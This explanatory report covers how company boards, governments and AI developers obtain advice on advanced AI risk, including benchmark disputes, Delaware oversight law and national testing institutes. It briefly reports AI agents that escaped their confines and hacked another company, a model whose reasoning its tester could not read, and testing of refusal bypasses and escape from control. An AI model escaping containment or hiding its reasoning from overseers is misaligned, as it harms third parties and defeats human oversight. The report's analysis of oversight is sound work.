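# Advising boards, governments and executives on AI risk: who gives the advice and whether interdisciplinary foresight works

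## What boards, governments and executives need to know about advanced AI

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. A few companies, called AI developers, train these systems. Many more organisations buy and use them, and governments must decide how much to regulate them. Most of the people making these decisions have no technical training in AI, so they turn to AI researchers, forecasters, economists, lawyers and ethicists for advice. These advisers have different expertise, and a minister who asks the wrong one can get a confident but unhelpful answer.

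Company directors deal with advanced AI mostly as buyers. A typical decision is whether to approve a large contract for one developer's model that thousands of employees will use in their daily work. Legal 500's *AI In The Boardroom* (2026), a guide for directors in the UK, advises that they must oversee and challenge AI as they would any other strategic risk, but need not become AI experts. American courts have often held directors liable for making decisions without informing themselves, according to Mondaq's *Board Oversight In The Age Of AI*, though directors under Delaware law may rely on outside experts whom they reasonably believe to be competent. The purchase may also not produce the expected results. *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), by the law firm A&O Shearman, cites a KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in which only 11% of organisations reported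 turning AI into measurable outcomes at scale.

Ministers and legislators set rules for others. For example, they may have to decide whether a developer needs official approval before releasing a powerful new model. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, describe American leaders as swinging between actively promoting AI, letting the industry regulate itself and requiring strict approval before release. In the autumn of 2026, AI executives met at the White House and agreed to voluntary internal controls, outside audits and broader board oversight. The Korea Times (2026), in *AI's risks are no reason for panic*, welcomed the agreement as a useful start, but Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

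Executives at an AI developer decide whether to release or withhold a model. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and by mid-October it had withheld a newer model over safety concerns.

### Three questions inside one decision

Each of these decisions involves three questions: what the systems can do, what will follow from their use, and which outcomes and risks are acceptable. People easily conflate them. For example, an adviser who tells a board that a model "isn't ready" has usually given an opinion on all three.

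Suppose the directors of a health insurer are considering a contract for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026. They want it to extract figures from spreadsheets and reports for the staff who assess claims. Published evidence of what the system can do includes its score on a benchmark (a standard set of scored tasks) from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark uses real files of this kind, and one task is to work out what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), the model answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts.

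Someone who knows how such tests work can explain that number to the board. The number counts only the questions that the model got right every time, so its accuracy on a single attempt is at least that high and probably higher. But the model got more than a third of the questions wrong at least once, and an employee who asks only once cannot tell which answers are unstable. The insurer's own files may also differ from those in the test, and probably only a trial would show whether they do.

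The effects of using the model depend on people, money and law, and skill at testing models gives no special insight into these. Eva Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* describes decision-support tools that in effect settle decisions because employees routinely defer to them, and document-summarising systems that staff later use to rank or screen the documents. The same error rate does far more damage if the claims handlers stop checking than if they check every figure. A manager who has run such a change in how staff work, or an economist who has studied several, is likely to know more about these effects than a machine-learning researcher.

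The directors also have to decide which errors the insurer should accept. They need to judge how many wrongly refused claims a given saving would justify, and whether an error that falls on a sick customer is worse than one of the same size that falls on the shareholders. They can't settle either question with more testing. A lawyer can tell them what they may not do, and an ethicist can explain which principle they are relying on and what it would imply in other cases, but the directors are responsible for the choice.

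A legislator faces the same division. Whether models can break into computer networks unaided is one question, and whether attackers or defenders would gain more from that ability is another. The legislator must separately decide how long a delay to useful products the public should bear for the sake of safety.

### Forecasts, scenarios and foresight

A contract or statute usually outlasts the AI model that prompted it, so advisers have to write about the future, whether through forecasts, scenarios or foresight. A forecast gives a probability or number for an outcome that someone can later check. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, used to test a plan rather than to make a prediction. Foresight is organised work on several possible futures to inform a present decision. The UK Government Office for Science's *A Brief Guide to Futures Thinking and Foresight* (2025)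 uses the word in much the same way, for the application of particular tools. These include scenarios and horizon scanning, which is the systematic search for early signs of threats and opportunities.

An adviser might tell the insurer's board that there is a 70% chance that the developer will cut its price per token, the unit of text by which it charges, by at least a fifth within a year. The directors can check this forecast against the price list in twelve months, and over many such forecasts they can learn how good the adviser is.

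Another adviser describes a scenario in which the developer replaces the model in March. The new model treats missing entries differently, nobody at the insurer notices, and in the autumn a regulator asks who approved the change. The scenario may be improbable, and nobody will ever mark it right or wrong, but it shows the directors that their draft contract doesn't entitle them to be told when the model is replaced. The directors are doing foresight if they work through this scenario and two or three quite different ones before they sign, and ask how the contract would fare in each.

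A forecast can allow for sudden change, for example by putting a 20% probability on a break in a trend and 80% on its continuation, so some advocates of scenarios are too hard on forecasts. The OECD's *Futures and foresight* presents the two as complements but says forecasts work poorly in volatile conditions because they project the future in a linear way. Another OECD paper considers prediction "of limited benefit" where uncertainty is high. The better argument for scenarios is that a contract or a law also has to work in cases to which nobody can assign a credible probability.

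### Advisers who narrow the choice and advisers who widen it

Advisers also differ in what they try to do for the person they advise. The best-known account is in *The Honest Broker*, a book by the science policy scholar Roger Pielke, who gives a short version in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker of policy alternatives tries to clarify the range of options and sometimes to expand it. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which shows customers the trips they could take without telling them which to choose.

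Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, openly acted as an advocate in September 2026. He argued that a developer should first have to show someone with the power to refuse that it can keep its system under control, according to Scripps News' *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*. An honest broker advising on the same subject would present that rule alongside others and explain the likely consequences of each. If an executive saw only a choice between release and no release, the broker might suggest a third option. OpenAI chose such an option with GPT-6 Astra, giving a limited set of organisations access some days before ordinary subscribers, according to the company's announcement as quoted by Willison (2026) in *GPT‑6 Astra*.

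Pielke describes two further roles. The science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions, such as what a model scored and under which conditions. The pure scientist prefers not to engage at all, and Pielke doubts that such a person exists. He considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he warns about the stealth issue advocate, who disguises a preference as science. In AI, that could be an adviser who wants to halt development, or one who wants no regulation, and who presents that preference as the obvious conclusion from some test results.

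The broker's role fits the insurer's third question, about acceptable risk. Pielke's broker leaves the decision-maker to "reduce choice based on his or her own preferences and values", in a passage from the book quoted in The New Atlantis' *Devaluing Science*.

Critics doubt that anyone can give advice so impartially. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), contrasts Pielke with the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought all analysis serves some constituency. Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" admits this and still tries to help people solve a problem together, whereas an advocate tries to narrow their choices. The objection has some force, because somebody has to draw up the list of options, and an adviser who leaves off "do not sign" has narrowed the choice whatever he calls himself. Pielke partly agrees. He thinks one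 person will find it very hard to act as arbiter or broker on a contested subject, and he prefers committees for both roles. A board with a single adviser can at least ask which options the adviser left out, and why.

### Evidence that dates within months

Evidence about advanced AI can go out of date between one board meeting and the next, whereas advisers on most other subjects can work from evidence that is several years old. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is a well-documented example. It tests a model on turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Members of the public with no training for the task had solved every game.

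The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level is (human actions ÷ AI actions)², capped at 1. If a person needs 10 actions and a model needs 100, the model scores 1%. A model that finishes some levels inefficiently can therefore still get a very low score.

| Date (2026) | Model | Developer | Score | Test set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
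| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0.50% | Standard |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7.8% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 30.2% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 62.7% | Standard |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 99.9% | With the developer's own memory features |

The March figure comes from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, and the September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By 17 November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed 100% for GPT-6.2 and more than 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. These scores apparently come from the more favourable set-up, so they are not directly comparable with the March figure.

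In April, an adviser could correctly have told a minister that the best models failed at unfamiliar puzzle games that ordinary people could solve. By September, that advice was badly out of date. The test's designers had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need many more actions than a person, but GPT-6 Astra, with its memory features on, used fewer than the typical human player on 96% of levels. Alberto, a newsletter writer, made a better forecast in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* on 10 July, when he remarked that anyone who extended the line on the chart would expect models to max out the benchmark by the end of the year. He was half joking and didn't specify a set-up, which matters because by September models had maxed out the benchmark in one set-up but not the other.

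ARC Prize cautions that its games, unlike most work, have fixed rules and definite endings, so these results do not mean that AI became a hundred times more useful to an insurer over the summer. ARC Prize also does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence.

Commercial terms change as quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra came out eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra with token prices 20% lower, and OpenAI claims that it outperformed the earlier model on one test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A supplier may also change the product after the board has approved the contract. Legal 500's *Managing AI After Approval* (2026) warns that a supplier may substitute a new model or widen its access to customer information, and that many existing agreements may not give the customer adequate notice or a real right to assess the change. Erpenbach advises boards to treat a significant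 model update as a possible reason to review the system again.

Advice about priorities also ages. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* recommended that policymakers, "for the time being", give most of their time to risks more urgent than the loss of human control over AI. In mid-September 2026, Sanger and Volz's *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* described AI agents that had escaped their confines and hacked another company, and a government that could barely agree whether there was anything to worry about. The Brookings advice may still be sound. In October, the Korea Times argued for prudence over panic, saying that follow-up analyses had traced the incidents largely to flaws in oversight and engineering that known security practices can mitigate. But a minister could no longer rely on the 2025 judgement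 without asking someone to make the case for it again.

### Experts who disagree about the same figures

Newer evidence does not always bring agreement. When Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, ARC Prize credited stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raised the possibility that Anthropic, which developed the model after the test's format became public, had trained it on similar puzzles without using the real ones. Guanghan Ning, who keeps a private set of puzzle games, found a much smaller improvement. On one game that combined its rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test cannot establish what data Anthropic used. The explanation matters to a buyer because better general reasoning should help with a company's own unusual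 cases, while practice at puzzle games might not.

A few days later, OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, against the official 7.8%, after switching on two settings. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises old material instead of cutting it off. ARC Prize replied that a common set-up makes comparisons fair. Its co-founder François Chollet then accepted that general-purpose settings open to every customer are fair, provided that testers report them along with the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The size of the gain is unclear. OpenAI's post is titled *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), but a rise from 7.8% to 38.3% is nearly fivefold, so the two figures may be based on different sets of games.

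In September OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported the 99.9%, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* cited the 62.7%. A harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers and which tools it can use. Both numbers are correct. A briefing that compared July's 7.8% with September's 99.9% would credit the model with a gain that came partly from the harness.

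Such disagreements affect advice on regulation. The *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), produced partly by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a camp that takes superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) seriously. Its members may think cyberattacks by AI systems beyond human control could happen soon and want a revolutionary approach to regulation, while other camps draw milder conclusions.

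Many of the people who could clear up such disputes work for the developers. GZERO Media's September 2026 commentary *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* grants that AI executives' warnings reflect some legitimate concern, but adds that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public and that talk of all-powerful models helps to excite investors. Aguirre thinks the summer's incidents may have changed minds inside the companies. Both explanations could be true, and an adviser with a stake in the outcome can still be right. In the July dispute, OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it also knew better than the independent tester how to get the most out of its own model. Outsiders have less information. In the runs behind the 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra carried its reasoning from one move to the next in a form that ARC Prize could not read.

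## How company boards get advice on AI

Most company directors are outsiders who meet several times a year, and much of what they know about the company's AI systems comes from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check. They can also get advice from a fellow director with AI experience, a committee, consultants and lawyers, an advisory council or independent testers. The law leaves them largely free to choose among these sources, but they are still responsible for finding out about the company's most serious risks.

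### The duty to monitor

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so its courts largely decide what directors must do. The Caremark case of 1996 established that directors have a duty of oversight. Shareholders can sue directors who never set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or who set one up and then consciously ignored it. CLS Blue Sky Blog, Columbia Law School's forum on corporate law, traces both grounds to Caremark. Such claims rarely succeed, because shareholders have to show bad faith and not just poor judgement. The judge in Caremark called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, as quoted in *Duty of Oversight* (2026).

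In Marchand v. Barnhill (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders pursue a claim that the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had no board-level system for monitoring food safety. Managers had received reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in some of the company's plants. They briefed the board on general operational issues and decided for themselves whether to include food safety. According to JD Supra, the court thought the directors' duty of oversight would mean nothing if this arrangement were enough for a "mission critical" risk. The court also found that Blue Bell's compliance with food regulations did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

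Directors still have wide discretion over the design of their oversight system. They must make a good-faith effort to put a reasonable one in place at board level, according to the court ruling quoted in the American Agricultural Law Association's *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*. That standard doesn't require them to appoint an AI expert, form a committee or hire an outside adviser, and they can make a bad decision without breaching it.

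Boeing's shareholders have sued its directors twice over safety oversight, with different results. The first lawsuit survived an attempt to dismiss it and ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements of its kind. *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) recounts that the board had created an aerospace safety committee after the 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Shareholders sued again after a door plug blew out of a Boeing jet in flight in January 2024, but the court dismissed their claims on 13 August 2026. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that frequent reports of serious problems are not enough to prove bad faith. Shareholders must show that the warning signs clearly pointed to illegality or imminent damage, that the directors consciously ignored them, and that the signs were closely related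 to the harm that followed.

*How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reports that no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026. The health insurer that is considering GPT-6.2 Astra could plausibly face such a claim. If staff wrongly refuse treatment because the model misread files, customers may be harmed and the company may break insurance law. A retailer that uses the same model to draft advertisements probably faces no comparable risk. An AI project that merely loses money is also a weak basis for a claim. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, the Court of Chancery declined to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business risk.

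The insurer's directors would therefore probably meet their legal duty if they received regular reports on errors in claims handling, discussed them and followed up on the serious errors. They could still approve a bad contract, because meeting the duty does not ensure that the reports are good.

### What management tells the board

Boards learn about AI mainly from management. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance, an association of corporate secretaries and in-house lawyers, asked the society's members in March and April 2026 how their boards had improved their knowledge of AI over the previous six months. In Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 77% of the 69 respondents at public companies reported management briefings and 26% presentations by outside experts. Only 14% said their board had considered AI expertise when recruiting directors.

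These briefings are useful because managers know which systems the company uses, what they cost and where they have failed. An outside consultant might need weeks to find this out. But the executive who reports on a new system is often the one who wants to buy it. If the insurer's head of operations negotiated the contract with OpenAI, he has a reason to describe the trial results favourably, even if every figure he gives is correct.

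Boards could correct for this by also hearing from executives whose job is to look for problems, but most do not. Deloitte's larger survey asked 700 directors and executives in 56 countries which managers talked to the board about AI. Seventy-two percent named the chief information or technology officer, while only 12% named the chief risk officer and 12% the chief information security officer (Marks, Abrash and Probst, *Governance of AI*, 2025).

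The reports may also contain few numbers. Only about 15% of boards receive AI-related metrics, according to McKinsey's *The AI reckoning*, which draws partly on interviews with directors from 75 boards. One measure McKinsey recommends is the override rate, or how often employees reject what the system proposes. If the insurer's override rate fell from 8% to 1%, the model might have improved, or claims handlers might have stopped checking its figures. Somebody would have to recheck a sample of the claims to find out which.

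Managers may not have the information themselves. In April 2026, Morgan Stanley surveyed 200 executives involved in AI governance at companies around the world for *How Boards and Executives Are Governing the Rise of AI* (2026). Only 41% said their company had a complete formal inventory of its AI models with an owner assigned to each, and the same share said it had formal testing procedures fully in place. A board can ask for both, and it can decide in advance which incidents managers must report to it and how quickly. That would address the weakness in Marchand, where managers chose what the directors heard.

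Boards can also press managers to adopt AI too quickly. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed 351 chief executives and 274 directors for *CEOs and Boards Are Aligned on AI in Theory* (2026). About 60% of the chief executives thought their boards were rushing AI adoption, and more than a third thought directors overestimated how much human work it could replace. A manager who expects an impatient board has less reason to report a disappointing trial. But chief executives have an interest in describing their critics as ill-informed, and the survey can't show which side was right about any particular company. Its sample also differs from those in most research on boards, since 76% of respondents represented private companies.

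BCG suggests that directors who know little about AI push for speed because they fear missing out. There is very little evidence for this, because the comparison uses only the directors who said they were uncertain of their own knowledge, apparently 2% of the 274 directors, or about five people.

### Committees, consultants, councils and testers

A board committee gives a few directors responsibility for AI and time to study it. In *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures* (2025), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the accounting firm EY found that about 40% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, disclosed that a committee was responsible for AI, up from 11% a year earlier.

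Most of them chose the audit committee, which already oversees financial reporting and often much else. Its members are used to asking for evidence and following up, but they then have to divide their attention between AI and the accounts. EY found that companies that assigned AI to another committee, such as a technology committee, described that committee's work on AI more fully and were more likely to write the responsibility into its charter. A fuller description does not prove better oversight, but a written charter makes it harder for everyone to assume that someone else is handling AI. A committee whose directors know nothing about AI will still depend on what management sends it.

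Consultants can compare the company with others, and law firms can explain new rules and draft contract terms. The Delaware rule lets directors rely on competent experts only if they do so in good faith and the experts were chosen with reasonable care. Gesser, Juergens and Regner (2026), in *Board Oversight of AI: Do Boards Need AI Experts?*, describe the rule as a defence in cases about the duty of care, which is the duty to make informed decisions. The insurer's directors could rely on a law firm's opinion about who is liable for a wrongly refused claim, but would be unwise to rely on its view of whether the model reads spreadsheets accurately.

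These advisers also have a financial interest in the advice they give. Deloitte, McKinsey and BCG publish much of the evidence that boards are unprepared for AI, and all three sell help with preparing. Gesser, Juergens and Regner, who tell boards that outside advisers can make up for missing expertise, are partners at Debevoise & Plimpton, a law firm that advises boards. All of this advice may be right, but a board should be careful about letting the firm that recommends a project also judge whether it worked.

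An outside advisory council can include people whom the company could not or would not hire, such as a patients' representative or a critic of automated decisions. Few companies have anything similar. Rizak and Lomax (2025), of the advisory firm ISS-Corporate, found in *AI in Focus in 2025* that 2% of S&P 500 companies had an AI ethics board or comparable body in 2024, and some of these were internal teams of staff from several disciplines. A council normally has no vote, and it sees only what the company shows it. The insurer could give a council more influence by promising in advance that the board will receive the council's advice unedited and answer it in writing.

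Independent testers can supply new evidence about the system itself, which the other advisers mostly can't. For example, a tester could run GPT-6.2 Astra on a thousand old claims whose correct figures are known and report the errors directly to the board. But the results apply only to the version tested. The tester also needs access, so the insurer has to secure audit rights before it signs the contract.

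Shareholders asked for third-party evaluations or impact assessments in most of the AI-related proposals they made to American companies in 2024, according to Rizak and Lomax.

### How many boards have an AI expert

Published estimates of AI expertise on boards vary widely. *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026), an announcement by the business research organisation The Conference Board, reports that 83% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. It puts disclosed AI expertise among directors at 2.7%.

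The two figures measure different things, so the contrast is less alarming than it sounds. A company has good legal reasons to mention AI among its risks, and adding a paragraph takes almost no effort. It has much less reason to label a particular director as an AI expert. Some of the 83% may therefore not have studied the risk, and directors can understand it without being counted in the 2.7%.

The often-quoted figure of 13%, from Nikitas's *AI Governance Appears on Corporate Radar*, is the share of companies with at least one director who has AI expertise. It is compatible with 2.7% of directors having that expertise. If every board had ten members and no two experts sat on the same board, that would be enough to put an expert on 27% of boards. The Conference Board's announcement is unclear about whether its figures are shares of directors or of companies, because one of its headings treats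 the matching figure for technology skills as a share of companies.

The 13% figure is also old. It comes from shareholder documents filed between September 2022 and September 2023, according to ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI*, though Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* called it a recent finding. Rizak and Lomax repeated the count for 2024 and got 20%. Their definition is generous, because a director can qualify through a past or present job at a company in AI or a "relevant industry", a seat on such a company's board, a certificate in AI or a related job title.

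Two later counts use data from ISS, a firm that advises institutional investors. Morgan Stanley's analysis covers only the S&P 500, while ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) covers a much broader group of companies, many of them small.

| Count | Companies and date | Who counts as an expert | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitas | S&P 500, 2022–23 | Director with AI-related expertise | 13% of companies |
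| Rizak and Lomax | S&P 500, 2024 | Director with a relevant job, board seat, certificate or title | 20% of companies |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500, 2025 | Director with disclosed AI expertise | 2.7% of directors |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies, January 2026 | Director with disclosed "specialized AI skills" | 16% of companies |
| Morgan Stanley | S&P 500, June 2026 | Non-executive director whom ISS identifies as having AI skills | 68% of companies, about 20% of such directors |

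Much of the rise from 20% to 68% of S&P 500 companies in about two years must come from existing directors who learned about AI, companies that began to mention it, or a change in who counts as an expert, rather than from recruitment. Morgan Stanley found that 62% of the directors with AI skills had joined their boards in 2022 or earlier, when ISS-Corporate could find an expert at only 11% of companies. The gap between 2.7% and 20% of directors in neighbouring years points mostly to a change in who counts.

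Figures on board oversight have the same problem. McKinsey reported that 39% of the Fortune 100 disclosed some form of board oversight of AI as of 2024, counting a committee, a director with AI expertise or an ethics board. Rizak and Lomax used a similar definition for the whole S&P 500 and got 31%, which is probably lower because the largest companies disclose more. ISS-Corporate's *Artificial Intelligence and Governance* gives only 22% for the S&P 500 in 2025, apparently because it leaves out companies whose only form of oversight was a director with AI expertise. Oversight itself is unlikely to have declined.

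Surveys record opinions of how much boards know about AI. In Deloitte's international survey, 66% of respondents said that their boards had "limited to no knowledge or experience" of AI, down from 79% in the previous edition. Axios attributes the 66% figure to McKinsey, which was quoting Deloitte, according to the footnotes in a reposted copy of McKinsey's *The AI reckoning* (2026). Of the directors BCG surveyed, 75% rated their knowledge as equal to or ahead of their peers'. This is consistent with Deloitte's result, since directors may know as much as their peers when none of them knows much. In a Conference Board survey of 130 executives, 23% called their board highly fluent in AI. These executives worked in governance, sustainability and corporate citizenship (Morrison, *AI Governance*, 2026), so they were judging the directors rather than themselves.

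None of these surveys tested what directors know. A board could check its own members' knowledge by asking them, before the next briefing, to explain what the 62.5% in OpenAI's test of GPT-6.2 Astra means.

### Whether to appoint a designated expert

The main argument for an expert director is that someone on the board must be able to recognise a poor answer. Suppose the insurer's head of operations reports that the model was 95% accurate in the trial. A director with experience of testing would ask who chose the files, whether they included the messy ones and what happened in the other 5% of cases. The other directors may not know to ask these questions. An expert director also attends every meeting, has a vote and can demand documents, whereas a consultant leaves when the contract ends. McKinsey considers this expertise necessary at companies building new businesses on AI, and wants their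 boards to have enough experienced directors to challenge management credibly.

Gesser, Juergens and Regner are more doubtful about appointing an AI expert to the board. Few people have both deep AI expertise and the other qualities a public company needs in a director, and they think very few companies depend on AI heavily enough to need one. Other directors may defer to the expert and stop asking questions, or feel less need to learn about AI themselves. Many candidates have worked in the technology industry, so they may own shares in AI companies or have business ties to suppliers. The three lawyers still advise companies to appoint an AI expert if they find one who would be a good director in other respects.

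The worry about deference may apply to many companies. In the five sectors where AI-skilled directors are most common, ISS found only 128 companies with two or more of them. It warns that many boards depend on a "lone expert" and would have nobody able to judge the subject if that person left. Having an expert doesn't guarantee good procedures either, since 16% of the companies had an AI-skilled director but only 9% disclosed an AI policy.

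Boards have more experience with financial experts than with AI experts. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American public companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert. DeFond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees of Boards of Directors?*, studied how share prices reacted when companies appointed new members to these committees. Prices rose on average when the new member had accounting expertise, but not when the person qualified as a financial expert more broadly, for example by having run a company. The gain appeared only at companies whose governance was already fairly strong. Share prices reflect what investors expect, not what the director later achieves. Still, the result is a reason to distrust broad definitions of AI expertise, under which a former sales manager at a software company might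 qualify.

The evidence on conflicts of interest is more worrying. *Financial Expertise of Directors* (Güner, Malmendier and Tate, 2008) found that companies with commercial bankers on their boards raised more outside finance, but the extra money went mostly to firms with good credit and poor investment opportunities. Investment bankers on boards were associated with larger bond issues and worse acquisitions. This pattern is consistent with directors steering companies towards what banks sell. A director with ties to an AI developer could similarly steer the insurer towards a larger contract than it needs, perhaps without noticing.

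In 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed requiring companies to disclose their directors' cybersecurity expertise. It dropped this requirement from the final rule in 2023, having accepted that directors with general risk-management skills can often oversee cybersecurity well. The SEC was judging a disclosure rule, and did not test which boards suffered fewer breaches.

In a 2025 MIT study cited by McKinsey, companies with digitally and AI-savvy boards had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above that of their peers. But profitable companies can more easily attract sought-after directors and pay for new technology, so the figure doesn't show that the directors caused the higher returns.

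On this evidence, a designated expert is worth having if the person has recently built or tested AI systems, has no stake in a supplier and can contribute to the rest of the board's work. The experience must be recent because knowledge of AI dates quickly. Most companies will struggle to find such a person, so the insurer would probably do better to teach all its directors the basics and pay an independent tester who reports to the board, not management. Executives in The Conference Board's survey also slightly favour education, with 26% planning more AI education for the board or staff and 21% planning to add directors with AI or technology expertise.

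### The boards of AI developers

An insurer's board can refuse to buy a model, but an AI developer's board has to decide whether the model should exist in its current form and who may use it. A mistake could harm people who never dealt with the company. For a developer, the safety of its model is as likely as any risk to count as mission-critical in the sense of Marchand. Directors also depend for most of what they know on management, which may not tell them everything. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

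OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, among the members. That September, the company made it a committee of independent directors, chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The board appoints the members, and management briefs them on safety evaluations before major releases. They can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee would belong to the nonprofit parent and could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds allowed it.

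This is a real power, and Kolter has the recent technical experience that most boards lack. Outsiders can't easily tell how the committee uses this power. OpenAI has said the committee reviewed the safety assessment of its o1 model in 2024. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

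Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works by electing some of the company's directors, using a special class of stock. This right grew over time to cover a majority of the board. The directors it has chosen include Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Anthropic must also notify the trustees of certain actions that would significantly change its business. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic from which they could profit, and they choose their successors in consultation with the company.

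The trust can't itself stop a model from being released. It would have to elect directors who would, and that may take too long to affect the decision. A large enough majority of Anthropic's shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Supporters can reply that directors chosen by people with no financial stake may be more willing to accept a costly delay. But the trustees' main influence comes from choosing good directors well before a crisis, and Kreps and Hastings brought more experience of running technology companies than of AI safety.

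In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see what a board never does, such as how a model behaves during training or in internal use months before its release. Their independence will depend on who selects and pays them, and on whether the company can end their access after an unwelcome finding. Access alone would not let them stop anything. They would be more useful to directors if they could report to the board's safety committee without going through management. Publishing their findings would also help people outside the company.

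The voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for a board committee and an external auditor, but it gives neither the legal power to block a release. Wheeler objects that the companies define the scope of their own oversight, which matters especially for the auditor. A financial auditor checks accounts against standards that the company did not write. An AI auditor limited to checking whether a developer followed its own procedures could give a clean report on a dangerous model.

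## How governments get scientific advice on advanced AI

Britain and the United States employ their own staff to test advanced models, sometimes before public release, whereas company boards usually have to pay an outsider. These testers work in small technical institutes and can tell ministers, for example, how well a model breaks into a simulated computer network. Governments also consult independent panels of scientists, who review existing research and can report how far scientists agree about the danger of such abilities. The panels rarely run experiments and may report only once a year. Ministers hear from companies and campaigners too, in private briefings and public hearings.

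The UN's AI panel found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess the most capable new models, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. These countries have to rely on panels, on whatever the institutes publish, or on the developers.

### Two national testing institutes

The UK government founded its institute in November 2023 and has called it the AI Security Institute since February 2025. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A recent executive order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence"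 in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

Both institutes need a developer's consent to test a model kept on the developer's own servers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the American institute access to major new models before and after release, and the British institute has similar voluntary arrangements. Testers may get more access than ordinary customers, such as a version of the model without its usual refusals, but the developer decides how much they see and how long they have. Models that anyone can download are easier to test, so CAISI could evaluate the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models in 2025 without the company's help.

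Much of the testing concerns misuse. Staff give a model tasks in hacking, biology and chemistry, and try to get past its refusals with prompts. The British institute also studies whether a model could escape human control. The developer normally receives the detailed findings so that it can fix weaknesses before release. The institute's government can also use them, but the public sees only a selection.

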